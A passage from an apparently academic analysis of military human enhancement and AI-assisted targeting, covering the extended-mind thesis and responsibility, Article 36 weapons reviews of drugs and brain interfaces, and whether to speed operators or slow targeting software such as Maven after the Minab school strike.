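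In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) argue that a device might be part of someone's thinking without being part of the *agent*, the one who acts and is responsible for the action. They imagine a man, Riku, who can't read other people's emotions until he wears a helmet that detects them. The helmet lets him recognise that he has upset someone, so he becomes responsible for his behaviour in situations where he previously was not. Another man, Jari, buys a memory enhancer that starts to feed him vivid false memories. He is then less responsible than before, because he is reasoning from events that never happened. They suggest that Riku's helmet is part of what makes him a moral agent, while Jari's device suppresses the moral agency he already had.

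The same headset could resemble both devices in these examples. When it wakes the operator up, it helps him respond to reasons, and when it hides the bus, it takes a reason away from him. But we have to work out whether the headset helped him judge before we can classify it as part of the agent, and by then we already know what we wanted to know about his control.

The thesis might make more difference to how others may treat the operator. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* examines what the thesis would mean for that right. A commander who changed the headset's threshold between missions without telling the operator might then be altering the operator's mind rather than adjusting air force property.

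### Trust and supervision

The condition of automatic trust is a serious problem for using the thesis to defend human control. Clark writes that information from the tool "should not usually be subject to critical scrutiny", unlike other people's opinions. But a weapons supervisor's job is to scrutinise the software's output. The more he does this, the less the headset counts as part of his mind. If he stops checking, the headset may qualify, but he is no longer supervising the software.

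*Phenomenal transparency and the boundary of cognition* holds that a tool extends the mind only if the user employs it transparently, roughly as a practised writer uses a pen without thinking about it. An operator who pauses to wonder whether the headset has hidden something is thinking about the headset, so on this view the headset is not extending the operator's mind at that moment.

A defender could point to the word "usually". People trust their memories by default but check them when something seems wrong, and an operator could treat his headset the same way. Telakivi and colleagues describe a taxi driver who treats her navigation app like this, following it without question as long as everything seems to go well. This works because she can see a closed road through the windscreen. The dimmed feed gives the operator no such sign, so he would trust the headset just when he ought to check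 it.

Enemy deception gives the operator another reason to keep checking what the interface tells him. Kim Sterelny objected to the extended mind because tools like notebooks sit in a shared space where others can sabotage them or deceive their users, while signals inside the body need less checking. Clark replied that people don't check everything they perceive, as stage magic and experiments in which viewers miss large changes in a film show, and that the mind can extend into the world where they don't check. That may explain how a tool could become part of the mind, but it is a poor reason to trust one in war, where opponents disguise trucks and build decoys.

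The conflict is less severe if the operator trusts the headset only for some things. He can safely take the drones' fuel levels from it as automatically as he takes a telephone number from memory, because a mistake would soon show and would rarely kill anyone on the ground. But he needs to check deliberately who a target is and whether civilians are present. The headset would then be outside his mind for the decisions that meaningful human control is about.

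If an air force still insisted that the operator and his headset were one mind, someone else would have to supervise it, such as the colleague with an unfiltered screen.

### A group with one human member

Perhaps the operator and the machine form a group that decides together. Companies and committees can act in ways that no single member chose, and something similar happened with the bus. The software classified the truck as carrying a mortar crew but did not assess whether the bus passengers' lives outweighed the target. The operator would have weighed their lives if he had seen the passengers. The pair went ahead with the strike although neither had made the proportionality judgment on which its lawfulness depended.

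Telakivi and colleagues adopt Hernández-Orallo and Vold's 2019 distinction between extended and collective agents. An agent *A* that uses a non-autonomous AI tool *E* forms an extended agent with it, written *A*[*E*]. A collective agent, written *A* + *E*, requires both members to be autonomous. By that test, a headset that dims a feed when a number crosses a threshold could not be a member of a collective agent. An AI system that planned the search, chose which drone to send, and argued with the operator about the target would be a more plausible member.

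Even if the operator and interface did form a single decision-maker, making only half of the decision wouldn't usually halve the operator's responsibility for the deaths. If two soldiers agree to shoot a prisoner and fire together, each is fully guilty of murder. Joining a group doesn't reduce a member's responsibility if he understood what the group was doing.

An operator who did not understand the filter may well bear a smaller share of the blame. A human colleague can explain himself, pay compensation or go to prison, but philosophers still disagree about whether a machine could be responsible for anything. If we assigned half of the blame to the headset, our way of dividing it would create a responsibility gap. It makes more sense to look for the missing share among the people who designed the filter, tested it and ordered the operator to wear it, since they are also members of the group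 and can all be called to account.

### Centaurs and minotaurs

Even when a human and a machine are true partners, one can lead the other. The defence analyst Paul Scharre popularised the *centaur* as an image of humans and machines fighting together, with a human head directing a powerful mechanical body. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect many future teams to look more like the minotaur, which had a bull's head on a man's body, with people carrying out a machine's instructions.

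Sparrow and Henschke's main civilian example is Amazon's warehouses, where software tells workers what to fetch and where to find it. The software also chooses where to store goods to save time, so the workers could not find them without it. In 2023 Sparrow and Henschke thought that armies would also come to have software direct people, because AI was improving faster at planning and identifying targets than robots were at moving through mud or loading guns.

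That explanation fits an infantry squad better than a drone crew. The drone needs no human hands, so the operator is there only for his judgment and authority. If he merely confirms what the software proposes, his only physical contribution to the minotaur is pressing a button.

Sparrow and Henschke think some crews are already in this position. The US C-RAM system, a radar-guided gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, requires a person to authorise each engagement. Scharre presented it as a model centaur, but Sparrow and Henschke suspect it is a minotaur, because automation bias makes the person unlikely to object. They expect the problem to grow as the machines improve. Once the software is usually right and has more information than the soldier, overruling it endangers his comrades, so its advice becomes in effect an order. Enemark's pilot, for whom the idea of overriding the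 drone no longer makes sense, would be an extreme case.

A low rejection rate doesn't show whether the operator or the machine is leading, however. Suppose two operators each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and each rejects 20. The first rejects 16 of the wrong ones and 4 good ones. The second rejects 20 roughly at random and on average catches fewer than one of the mistakes. Both approve 98 percent of what the machine proposes, but only the first is exercising much judgment. To tell them apart, an air force has to know which recommendations were wrong, and that usually means planting errors in a simulator.

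The answer also depends on where we draw the boundary of the team, as Sparrow and Henschke acknowledge. The operator directing five drones looks like a centaur, but if we include the software that directs the operator's attention, the team looks like a minotaur. If we also include the colonel who launched the mission and directs all of them, a human is in charge again. The exception is the decision about a bus that arrives after take-off, which the software may be leading.

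They don't think minotaurs are always a bad idea, because machines that direct soldiers could prevent attacks on friendly troops. At Tarnak Farm, a computer with information about the firing range could have ordered Schmidt to leave, and he and the Canadians would have been better off if he had obeyed. But somebody would have had to give the computer the airspace information that his squadron's planners filtered out, so the safety of following a machine depends on the people who supply its information.

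### Why the law can keep charging people

Sparrow and Henschke expect the law to assign responsibility for a minotaur's actions to a human further up the chain of command, whatever philosophers conclude about morality. There are good practical reasons for this, even if the extended-mind thesis is true.

A court needs a defendant who will still exist at the trial. The operator takes the headset off after his shift, another officer puts it on, and an engineer updates the software overnight. If the decision-maker was the operator together with that version of the headset, it no longer exists by morning. The law also relies on defendants being able to understand a charge, answer it and change their behaviour because of a penalty, and only the human part of the pair can do these things.

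The operator risks becoming a scapegoat because he is the part of the system that a court can punish. But a court can try him without assuming that he acted alone. It can still consider what the headset showed him and what he knew about the headset, and he keeps the defences he would otherwise have had.

Driving licences already work roughly like this. A short-sighted driver may have to wear glasses at the wheel, and the examiner tests her eyesight with them on. The test doesn't depend on whether the glasses are part of her visual system. The police charge her if she causes a crash because she left them at home, but they may have reason to investigate the optician if a lens was badly made. An air force could likewise test the operator and his headset together and still hold people, rather than the pair, responsible for what happened to the bus.

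## Must states review soldier enhancements as weapons?

States that have joined Additional Protocol I must review an enhancement if it helps to fire a weapon or choose its target. They usually don't have to review a drug that only keeps crews awake. A state can test the equipment together with its user without settling whether the enhanced soldier is himself a weapon, which lawyers have debated at length.

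### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The weapon should never enter service if every use would be unlawful, and the state has to restrict it if only some uses would be, for example by keeping it out of towns. The treaty doesn't define its key terms, and Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, reports considerable disagreement about what they cover.

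More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 known to carry out reviews. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, has described the procedures of nine: the United States, New Zealand, Britain and six other European countries, including Germany and Sweden. Governments rarely publish their reviews, so it is hard to tell whether any of them has reviewed a stimulant or a headset.

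The United States has not joined the Protocol. It reviews new weapons as a matter of policy and denies that customary law, which binds states regardless of treaties, requires these reviews. Israel, which has not joined either, calls reviews the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but does not call them a legal duty.

Buchan reads Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions as still giving both countries a narrower duty. The article obliges states to respect humanitarian law and ensure respect for it, and he infers that they must check a new weapon before their forces use it. Article 36 goes further because it applies from the research stage and covers every rule of international law that binds the state. For a brain implant, that could include the soldier's own right to bodily integrity.

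The Protocol doesn't specify who must do the review. A standing committee, a single official or even a commander with a legal adviser may do it, although Buchan doubts that a commander in the field would know enough about complex AI. Reviewing enhancements requires further expertise, because a lawyer who can read a ballistics report may not know what to ask about a drug trial.

### Weapons, means and methods

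*Soldier 2.0* (Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner, 2016) gives working definitions of three terms. A *weapon* is something used in combat that can injure or kill people, or damage or destroy objects. *Means of warfare* also covers weapon systems, platforms used for attack, and equipment used directly to deliver force. A *method of warfare* is a way of fighting, such as bombing or a particular tactic. A missile is a weapon, the armed drone that carries it is a means, and attacking convoys with groups of five drones is a method.

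Moulin's *No More Humans?* shows that national definitions of "means" of warfare differ. Germany includes any instruments that affect offensive or defensive capacities without being weapons themselves, while Britain's manual treats "means" and "weapons" as much the same thing. A headset that selects which drone feeds the operator sees easily fits the German definition, but it might escape review under the British wording because it injures nobody. The German definition is too broad if taken literally, since it would cover a modafinil tablet and possibly ordinary boots.

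### Is the enhanced soldier a weapon?

In *Enhanced Warfighters*, Lin, Mehlman and Abney (2013) suggested treating all soldiers as weapons under Article 36. They reasoned that an army that released a war rhinoceros in a city would have to review it because it might charge a child, and that an autonomous robot would need a review for the same reason. They then imagined replacing a soldier's knee with a robotic part, then the rest of his body, and finally his brain. The result is a robot, but no step clearly turned the man into a weapon. They admitted that a distinction can be real without a sharp boundary, since bald men differ from hairy ones even though no exact number of hairs separates them. But they thought it simpler to say that humans had been weapons all along.

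Their most persuasive example is a hypothetical "berserker" drug that makes soldiers vicious and indiscriminate. Such a drug ought to fail a legal review, but Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner hold that a drug given to a state's own troops is not a weapon, because the drug itself injures no enemy. They would still require states to review an enhancement as a method of warfare if it became an integral part of how units fight, and giving soldiers berserker pills before an assault would surely meet that test.

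It is better to review the practice of enhancing soldiers than to call the soldiers weapons. Unlike an animal, a soldier can understand the law, refuse an order and stand trial. Calling every soldier a weapon also doesn't help an air force decide which of its enhancements to test. Koecke adds that the label would reduce soldiers to instruments, contrary to the humanitarian spirit of the law. That objection is weaker if the label applies only during a review and takes away none of the soldiers' rights.

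In 2018, Rain Liivoja and Luke Chircop set a much higher threshold for treating a soldier as a weapon. In passages that Moulin quotes, they argue that a soldier on drugs would become a weapon only if technology erased his ability to exercise free will and turned him into an automaton or a "remotely controlled biological avatar". They find it easier to count a soldier as part of a means of warfare. If a weapon's interface relies on electrodes implanted in his brain, he is hard to separate from the weapon system, so he becomes a component of it. They say sensors outside the skull don't have this effect.

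Whether electrodes are implanted or worn in a cap is a poor guide to what needs testing, because either device can cause a gun to fire by mistake, and the signals from a cap are usually less clear. The difference does matter if the soldier is captured, because he can take off a cap but not an implant.

Koecke agrees that a soldier connected to a gun becomes part of a means of warfare. She argues that an enemy can fire a captured rifle but could not use the brain-controlled gun vehicle she considers without its operator, because the operator's brain functions as a component. The operator also remains a combatant, because he can switch the interface off and so is more than an instrument. Treating him as both a component and a combatant lets her review the man and the machine together, and she finds the system unlawful if it fires before he is aware of the target.

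The comparison with the rifle is weaker than it looks, because a pistol that unlocks only for its owner's fingerprint is also useless to the enemy, yet the owner is not part of the pistol. Koecke also relies on a definition of a weapon system that includes the personnel it needs, which would cover an ordinary tank crew. Her practical point is sound, though, because reviewers can't test a brain interface unless it is connected to a brain. They already have to consider how a weapon performs in its normal or expected use, and the normal use of an implant involves a person. They could classify the implant as the means of warfare without changing the soldier's status, and run the same tests.

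Sharp, in *Cognitively Enhanced Humans as Both Warfighters and Weapons of War*, takes the most extreme position. She imagines an interface built from chips that imitate the brain's ability to adapt, and argues that a human merged with it could be a weapon capable of an armed attack. If so, other states could use force in self-defence to stop anyone from building it. The argument assumes that the interface would unlock great unused mental powers, but there is no good evidence that such powers exist. States could also use the argument to justify attacking laboratories over a weapon that may never work.

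### Two armies and a brain interface

*Cyborg Soldiers* (Lubell and Al-Khateeb, 2022) begins with a hypothetical war. State A's soldiers have interfaces that share what they see and hear with armed drones and let them command the drones by thought. State B wants to disrupt the link, but this could cause permanent brain damage to anyone nearby who has an interface, including people who control no drones. State B has also captured one of the soldiers. His guards can't tell whether his interface is still transmitting, or whether he could use it to launch a strike from his cell.

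Lubell and Al-Khateeb conclude that only some brain interfaces need a weapons review. An interface that monitors a soldier purely for medical care does not, but one that can also stimulate his brain to improve his performance may, as may one that links him to an AI system for finding targets. Their main reason is that an interface that scans for threats can help to form a soldier's intention, whereas people normally use weapons to carry out intentions they already have. They compare its alert to a comrade shouting that there is an enemy to the left. A soldier who turns and fires at once has no time to question the alert, so reviewers should examine how reliable the alerts are and how they change what he does. One risk is that software trained on wars in a single region could learn to associate certain ethnic groups with the enemy.

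Classifying the interface also affects how the enemy may attack it. The law forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but it tolerates worse injuries from weapons aimed at equipment. An anti-tank shell may lawfully burn the crew, for example, because destroying the tank has great military value. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner note that if an implant counts as equipment separate from the soldier, an enemy might use the same argument to defend a weapon that overloads the implant and damages the soldier's brain. They think this could even be lawful if there were no other way to remove the threat, although states might eventually ban it as they banned blinding lasers. The laser ban protects only unenhanced eyes, so it probably wouldn't cover a soldier with an optical implant. Vassiliou (2021), writing for Finabel, the European Army Interoperability Centre, called for more international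 debate on how to protect augmented soldiers from such countermeasures.

State B's brain-damaging signal might also injure medics or wounded soldiers, whom State B is forbidden to attack. Lubell and Al-Khateeb would therefore require State B to study all the foreseeable effects before using the signal.

Capture is the hardest part of the case. The law protects people who surrender because they are no longer a threat, but a soldier can't lay down an implant. If he pretended to surrender and then used it to call in a strike, he would commit *perfidy*, the crime of faking a protected status to kill, injure or capture an enemy. Guards who feared this might stop accepting surrenders. Lubell and Al-Khateeb propose that he declare the implant and show that it is off, and that his captors have some way to check that it isn't transmitting. They also want designers to ensure that a foreign doctor can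 treat him without a secret manual. A state could require all of this if it reviewed the implant before surgery, but afterwards it may be too late.

### A tablet, two headsets and an implant

| Item | Is a review required? | What should testers measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Modafinil tablet | Usually not | How often tired crews rightly refuse to fire, and how confident they are |
| Stimulation headset used only in training | No | Whether trainees later make different targeting mistakes |
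| EEG helmet that hands tasks to the machine | Yes, if the tasks are part of an attack | What it hands over, and whether the crew notices and can take it back |
| Implant that fires a gun | Yes | How often the gun fires without a command, and whether it always stops on one |

A dextroamphetamine tablet is not a weapon, nor is it a means of warfare under most definitions. The best argument for a review is that a tactic that depends on the tablet is a new method of warfare. A bombing mission that no crew could finish without stimulants would fit that description. But B-2 pilots flew many of their longest sorties against Iraq without dextroamphetamine, so those missions did not strictly depend on it. Soldiers' use of drugs is also not new. Sharma and Jha (2025) write in *Super Soldiers* that forces who fought Western armies in the colonial wars took stimulants and hallucinogens.

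A headset used only in training could still affect an attack, because a removable device can leave lasting changes in the brain, as Lubell and Al-Khateeb point out. But ordinary training can do the same, and states don't submit shooting courses to Article 36 review. An air force would still be wise to test operators who trained with the headset, because stimulation might have taught them to spot trucks faster but not to notice a bus, which could lead to a dangerous mistake.

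The EEG helmet is the item most likely to escape a review it needs, because it looks like safety equipment. It is meant to relieve operators who are overloaded with information. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner cite an American helicopter attack that killed 23 Afghan civilians, in which officials found that information overload was an underlying cause. A review is hard to justify if the helmet only transfers fuel management to the autopilot, but a helmet that transfers target identification becomes part of how the system delivers force. Reviewers must then also examine the machine that takes over, because a drone that passed its review as a remotely controlled weapon might become an autonomous one whenever its operator is overloaded.

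A helmet could instead pass the decision to another person. Gielas suggests on the ICRC's blog that monitoring could detect an overloaded soldier and redirect the decision to a calmer colleague. That keeps a human in charge, but testers would need to check how much the colleague knows. If he takes over the truck decision with 15 of the 40 seconds left and has never seen the second feed, being calm won't do much to improve his decision.

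The implant requires a review on every view discussed here, because it is part of a system for firing a gun. Testers should have the soldier imagine the firing command, think about it without wanting to fire, and change his mind halfway. They should also test him while he is frightened or in pain, because both are normal in a firefight.

### Testing the person as well as the hardware

An enhancement that passes its tests may still affect the next soldier differently, whereas a rifle will usually behave the same way. The student pilots in Van Cutsem's study benefited from modafinil to very different degrees, although each one's response was stable. Trials are particularly likely to miss rare bad reactions. If a headset makes one user in 50 dangerously overconfident, a trial with 20 users has a 67 percent chance of including no such user. Testers would need about 150 users to have a 95 percent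 chance of including at least one. Few trials of brain stimulation have been that large, so a state would have to test each operator individually as well.

Reviewers would also learn little from testing a device on rested volunteers when it is meant for the 22nd hour of a shift. If a commander plans to use it on exhausted crews, exhaustion is part of its normal use.

Both the operator and the software may change after the tests. He may check the second feed carefully in his first week but stop by his tenth because he has come to trust the headset. As his brain signals drift, the classifier may also become less accurate at detecting when he is overloaded. If the software keeps learning from his data, the version in use may differ from the one that passed the tests. Buchan notes that developers can't always explain why modern AI systems act as they do, so it is risky to assume that a small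 change will have a small effect.

Engineers can also change the device through software updates. Correcting a spelling mistake shouldn't require a new review, but lowering the threshold at which the device dims an operator's feeds could matter more than fitting a new gun barrel. A sensible rule would require a new review when an update changes what the operator sees, the point at which the device intervenes, or the tasks it can take over from him.

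Article 36 applies at several stages, from study to adoption, and lets reviewers attach conditions. Buchan argues that commanders can also learn from a review how to use a complex technology lawfully. Approval for a headset might therefore cover only one version of the software, shifts of up to 12 hours, and operators who have passed an individual test within the past six months. A commander who wanted a 20-hour shift would have to ask for new tests.

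### Recent proposals

Legal scholars in 2026 still treat this question as unsettled. In *Means Methods and Machines*, Mahaseth (2026) asks when enhanced capabilities count as weapons, means or methods of warfare, and how the duty of review applies when the instrument is partly human.

Several proposals would regulate enhancements without settling whether states must review them as weapons. Gielas wants governments to make funding for military brain interfaces conditional on rigorous trials, and to set up boards that certify devices shown to reduce civilian harm. Certified products could receive faster approval or easier export. No such board existed when she wrote in August 2025, but she points out that armed forces already use legal reviews, compulsory tests and independent checks for weapons. She also discusses a proposal for patent offices to check applications for social harms, which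 would catch problems early but require examiners to learn about security and ethics.

A manufacturer could show that its headset reduces civilian harm on average even if it sometimes keeps the operator from noticing a bus. Review boards would therefore have to look at the kinds of mistakes operators make with it, as well as the number.

A policy brief from the Belfer Center at Harvard proposes an American review board made up of members from the different branches and cybersecurity experts. It mainly warns that the United States will lose its lead in human augmentation, though it also calls for the country to define legal and ethical limits. A board with both aims could face pressure to approve enhancements quickly.

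A *neurotechnology impact assessment* would be a broader solution. Before issuing any drug or device that alters how operators perceive or decide, an armed force would have to record what it had tested, on whom, and how the enhancement affected their ability to hold fire. This would cover the tablet and the training headset, which mostly fall outside Article 36. It would need a new national rule, and its value would depend on whether anyone outside the programme could read the results and stop the purchase.

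### Duties that apply without a review

The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every attack, regardless of what drugs or devices the operator uses. If a colonel knows that modafinil makes her crews overconfident, she must still take feasible steps to spare civilians, even if a lawyer has told her that the tablet is not a weapon. These steps may include having a second person check each target. Lubell and Al-Khateeb add that a commander who receives live data from soldiers' brains may have to act on signs of an impending crime. If she can also alter their behaviour through the device, her responsibility may be the same as if she had given them direct orders.

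States also owe duties to the soldiers themselves under human rights law and the rules of medical research. Some enhancements could make other duties impossible to fulfil. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner warn that a drug that permanently suppressed empathy might leave troops unable to treat the wounded and captured as humanely as the law demands.

The duty of precaution can also favour enhancement. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner report that most states see no obligation to acquire better technology, but that a state which has it must use it when feasible. If a headset helped operators notice buses, an air force that owned one might have to issue it. An operator could then face legal as well as military pressure to wear it. He would have some protection, because what is "feasible" depends on all the circumstances, which could include his refusal.

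## Should operators be made faster or machines slower?

In most attacks, militaries would do better to slow the machine, or at least the step between its recommendation and the strike. Drugs and brain interfaces might help an operator notice a target and respond sooner, but there is no good evidence that they help him weigh civilian lives faster. Against incoming missiles, slowing the machine won't work, so a commander has to decide in advance what the weapon may do.

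### One target every 86 seconds

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how fast attacks have become. American forces used the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources on one map, labels possible targets, and ranks the weapons for striking them. With its help they struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published in Newsweek. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that after three weeks the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, or one every three to five minutes.

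These averages don't measure how long anyone had to decide, because many teams work at once. If 50 teams had shared the first day's targets equally, each would have had 72 minutes per target. Staff may also have picked many of the targets weeks or months before the war. But a team with 72 minutes could spend nearly all of that time collecting pictures and choosing a bomb, leaving little time to ask whether the target was lawful.

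Nobody appears to have published how long reviewers spent. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that their time was "exceedingly small", but he gave no figure. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI had helped cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Those processes could be database searches rather than legal judgments.

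Baptist News Global's *AI goes to war and schoolchildren are dead* reports that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a team of 2,000 took 45 minutes to complete the targeting process. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the Maven project, said that before such software, staff spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If his estimate applied to those 45 minutes, the analysis took about 81 seconds. Software that eliminated the gathering could therefore make the process about 33 times faster without shortening the analysis.

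CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a briefing from a Washington think tank, credits Maven with a tenfold increase in the number of targets American forces can strike in a day. That increase alone doesn't show that people thought less about each target. But the briefing also reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the 2003 team of 2,000. This hundredfold reduction in staff is three times what Cukor's estimate can explain. Either the software did some of the analysis, or people did less of it, or many of the 2,000 had other work. CSIS says that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgment, but cites no measurement of either.

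On the first day of the war, a strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. The Pentagon had not released its inquiry by late November. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises what officials told Bloomberg about it. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and American databases still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images had shown a playground and separate entrances for years. Some analysts had noticed the changes, but the information never reached the main targeting database. The officials also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI.

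A stimulant would have been little help to a reviewer whose database was wrong, but a few more minutes might have been enough for him to open a recent picture. Planners may have wanted to strike everything at once for surprise, but a building would have stayed in place while someone checked it.

### What a pill or a headset can speed up

The drone operator with 40 seconds to decide about the truck has to do four things. He notices the alert and finds the truck. He works out whether it carries a mortar crew and who else is nearby. He weighs the expected harm against the military advantage. Then he approves or refuses the strike.

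A stimulant can help a sleepy operator perceive and act promptly again. He has to have taken it already, though, because drugs work too slowly to help at very short notice, as Enemark points out. A brain interface could draw his attention to the truck sooner and let him imagine pressing the button instead of physically pressing it.

The table shows what might happen to his 40 seconds. The figures are invented.

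| Stage | No interface | Interface, 40-second limit | Interface, 20-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | 8 s | 4 s | 4 s |
| Understanding | 14 s | 14 s | 14 s |
| Weighing | 15 s | 21 s | 1 s |
| Acting | 3 s | 1 s | 1 s |

The interface saves the operator six seconds. If the limit stays at 40 seconds, he can use the extra six to weigh the passengers' lives. If his commander sees that he is faster and halves the limit, he has one second to weigh them, even though the interface works as well as before.

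Devitt (2023) argues in *Meaningful Human Command* that training can speed up gut reactions somewhat, but that nothing can speed up reflective reasoning. That may be too absolute, since waking a half-asleep operator could make him reason faster, though only at his normal speed. Even then, the card-game experiments suggest that a stimulant may restore alertness without restoring judgment.

Koecke makes a similar point about interfaces. In her Mode A, the soldier imagines pressing a button, which saves only a little time because the soldier still has to decide. Mode B saves much more time because it leaves out the understanding and weighing.

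Software can help people understand a situation faster if it shows them the right evidence sooner. The Washington Institute reports that an American general credited AI with cutting the time it takes to get threat warnings to cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot who learns about a missile battery 20 minutes earlier has 20 more minutes to plan around it. A faster machine can therefore give people more time to think, as long as commanders don't use up that time on more targets.

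### The case for faster operators

Supporters of brain interfaces argue that machines will keep getting faster whatever anyone prefers. If people can't keep up, armies will have to choose between losing to a faster enemy and leaving decisions to software. Interfaces seem to offer a way to avoid both by helping people decide faster.

Anika Binnendijk and colleagues predicted for RAND in 2020 that brain interfaces might become the only way to keep people engaged in fast wartime decisions. They expected operators to control several machines at once by sending their thoughts to AI software. Nørgaard and Linden-Vørnle argued in 2021 that "cyborg and neurocognitive battle networks" could close the responsibility gap by keeping a human in the loop to apply legal and ethical judgment. Enemark quotes both to disagree with them.

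The RAND prediction concerns whether a person can still steer events, and an interface could plausibly help with that. Nørgaard and Linden-Vørnle also want the person to exercise judgment, which takes time that an interface may not provide. An operator with one second to weigh a strike is in the loop, and a court could easily identify him, but he has hardly applied the law.

Augmentation looks most useful when an operator has already decided what to do and only needs to act. If an operator sees a bus near the target after launching a missile, a faster abort command could save the passengers.

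### Enemark's warning

Enemark accepts that benefit and starts his argument from it. His fighter pilot flies close to the drones and so avoids the delay of a few seconds that satellite links add for an operator on another continent. A brain interface might save more time, since brain signals are quicker than hand movements. The pilot could divert a strike when a civilian walks into the target area, or stop a drone that has mistaken an airliner for an enemy aircraft.

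But Enemark fears that captors who can't jam a pilot's implant might kill him at once, or force him to have it surgically removed, so that he can't summon a drone. He also fears that they might kill captured pilots who have no implant, merely because they suspect one.

The other danger is that the pilot's thinking could merge with the drone's software if an interface sends the drone's data straight into his brain. A pilot who reads "enemy aircraft" on a screen can ask himself whether it is true. If the same information bypassed his senses, he might not be able to tell it from his own perception. He would then trust the machine completely and would no longer be supervising it. Enemark concludes that faster interventions aren't worth these dangers, and that air forces should keep requiring drones that a pilot can control without such an interface.

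The danger to prisoners is real but limited. It arises only with implants, as Enemark says, and a drone that needs fuel can't wait near a prison for long. Designers could also make the implant shut down when the pilot ejects, in a way his captors can check. The merging of thought is a more serious objection, but it hardly applies to a pill or to a cap that reads the brain and sends nothing back.

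An air force could get most of the benefit from a cap that transmits only a stop command. Before firing, the operator must establish that the target is lawful and the harm acceptable, whereas a single serious doubt is enough to justify stopping.

### What slowing a machine involves

Enemark also discusses a 2020 proposal by Gillespie to build limits into AI systems, for example on how fast they process data. He objects that such limits could conflict with the need to act before the enemy does. Yet his own recommendation has a similar effect, because if a drone is too fast for an unaided pilot to control, the air force has to slow it down, simplify its task or keep it out of combat.

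Limiting processing speed is a crude method because it would also delay warnings to cockpits. It makes more sense to slow the approval of strikes but not the flow of information.

The simplest way to slow the machine is to lock the approve button for a set time after each alert. Operators might just wait for it to unlock, so it would be better to keep it locked until they have opened the other feeds or a colleague has agreed. Another method is to cap the number of attacks. Koecke mentions limiting how many targets a gun may shoot within a given period.

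An air force can also give each operator fewer drones. Suppose each drone raises an alert every five minutes on average, at random times, and each alert takes 40 seconds to deal with. With five drones, alerts arrive once a minute on average, and the chance that another one arrives before he has finished is

1 − *e*^(−40/60) = 49 percent.

With two drones, it falls to 23 percent.

None of this necessarily means fewer strikes. The number of review teams that a campaign needs, working around the clock, is

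targets per day × minutes per target ÷ 1,440.

To give each of 1,000 targets half an hour, an army needs about 21 teams on duty at any time. The American military is large enough to staff that many, but it has been cutting its civilian harm staff. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reported in July that Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. One person checking 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift would have 43 seconds for each, while ten people dividing the targets among them would have about seven minutes for each.

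After Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and used more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*. That could work well if the software compares old records with recent images and blocks a strike when they conflict, because the fast check would then create a pause. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told Newsweek that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

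Slowing machines down has drawbacks and may harm civilians, since a mortar crew can keep firing during a pause. In the 40-second case, a one-minute pause would mean refusing the strike, because the truck would be among houses by the time the button unlocked. Refusing is right when a bus has stopped beside the truck, but it might be wrong on an empty road.

### Will the enemy wait?

An army that slows its machines may lose to one that doesn't. Koecke considers a version of this objection in her argument against Mode B and gives two replies.

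1. A ban applies to both sides. If the law forbids weapons that fire on unconscious reactions, the enemy may not use them either, so neither side is at a disadvantage.
2. Armies create the pace of combat through the weapons they choose. A party that adopts Mode B cannot then plead the resulting pace as its reason for needing Mode B. Lawyers have a general principle that a party may not contradict its own conduct in this way.

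Her first reply works less well for slowing machines in general. She recognises that a ban on Mode B would still let computers make decisions, and they can do so faster than any soldier. Both sides would have to accept limits on automated weapons too, and in November 2026 governments could not even agree to negotiate a treaty on them.

Governments could also cheat. A mandatory pause is harder to verify than a missile count, because it may be a single line of software that a government can delete after inspectors leave. An army that obeyed the rule could then have to fight at a pace it had not chosen, and Koecke's second reply would no longer apply to it. It would still owe the same duties to civilians, because an enemy's violations don't cancel them. But the law requires only feasible precautions, so an army under attack from a faster enemy could lawfully spend less time on some decisions.

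The number of decisions this applies to depends on the kind of fighting. A faster enemy forces haste when drones fight drones or a missile is heading for a ship. But an enemy that bombs an airfield within seconds of spotting it gives the defenders no reason to check less carefully whether a building in the enemy's territory is a school. The war in Iran also gives little support to the idea that an army must always strike as fast as it can. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that his list of designated targets was mostly exhausted, yet the fighting continued into November. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

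Missile defence is the hardest case for Koecke's replies, because the attacker determines how much time the defender has, and a ban on fast interfaces would not change that. If a ship's radar detects a missile 27 kilometres away, flying at 900 metres a second, the missile will arrive in 30 seconds. A 20-second pause would leave ten seconds to shoot it down, and an augmented sailor would gain perhaps a second or two.

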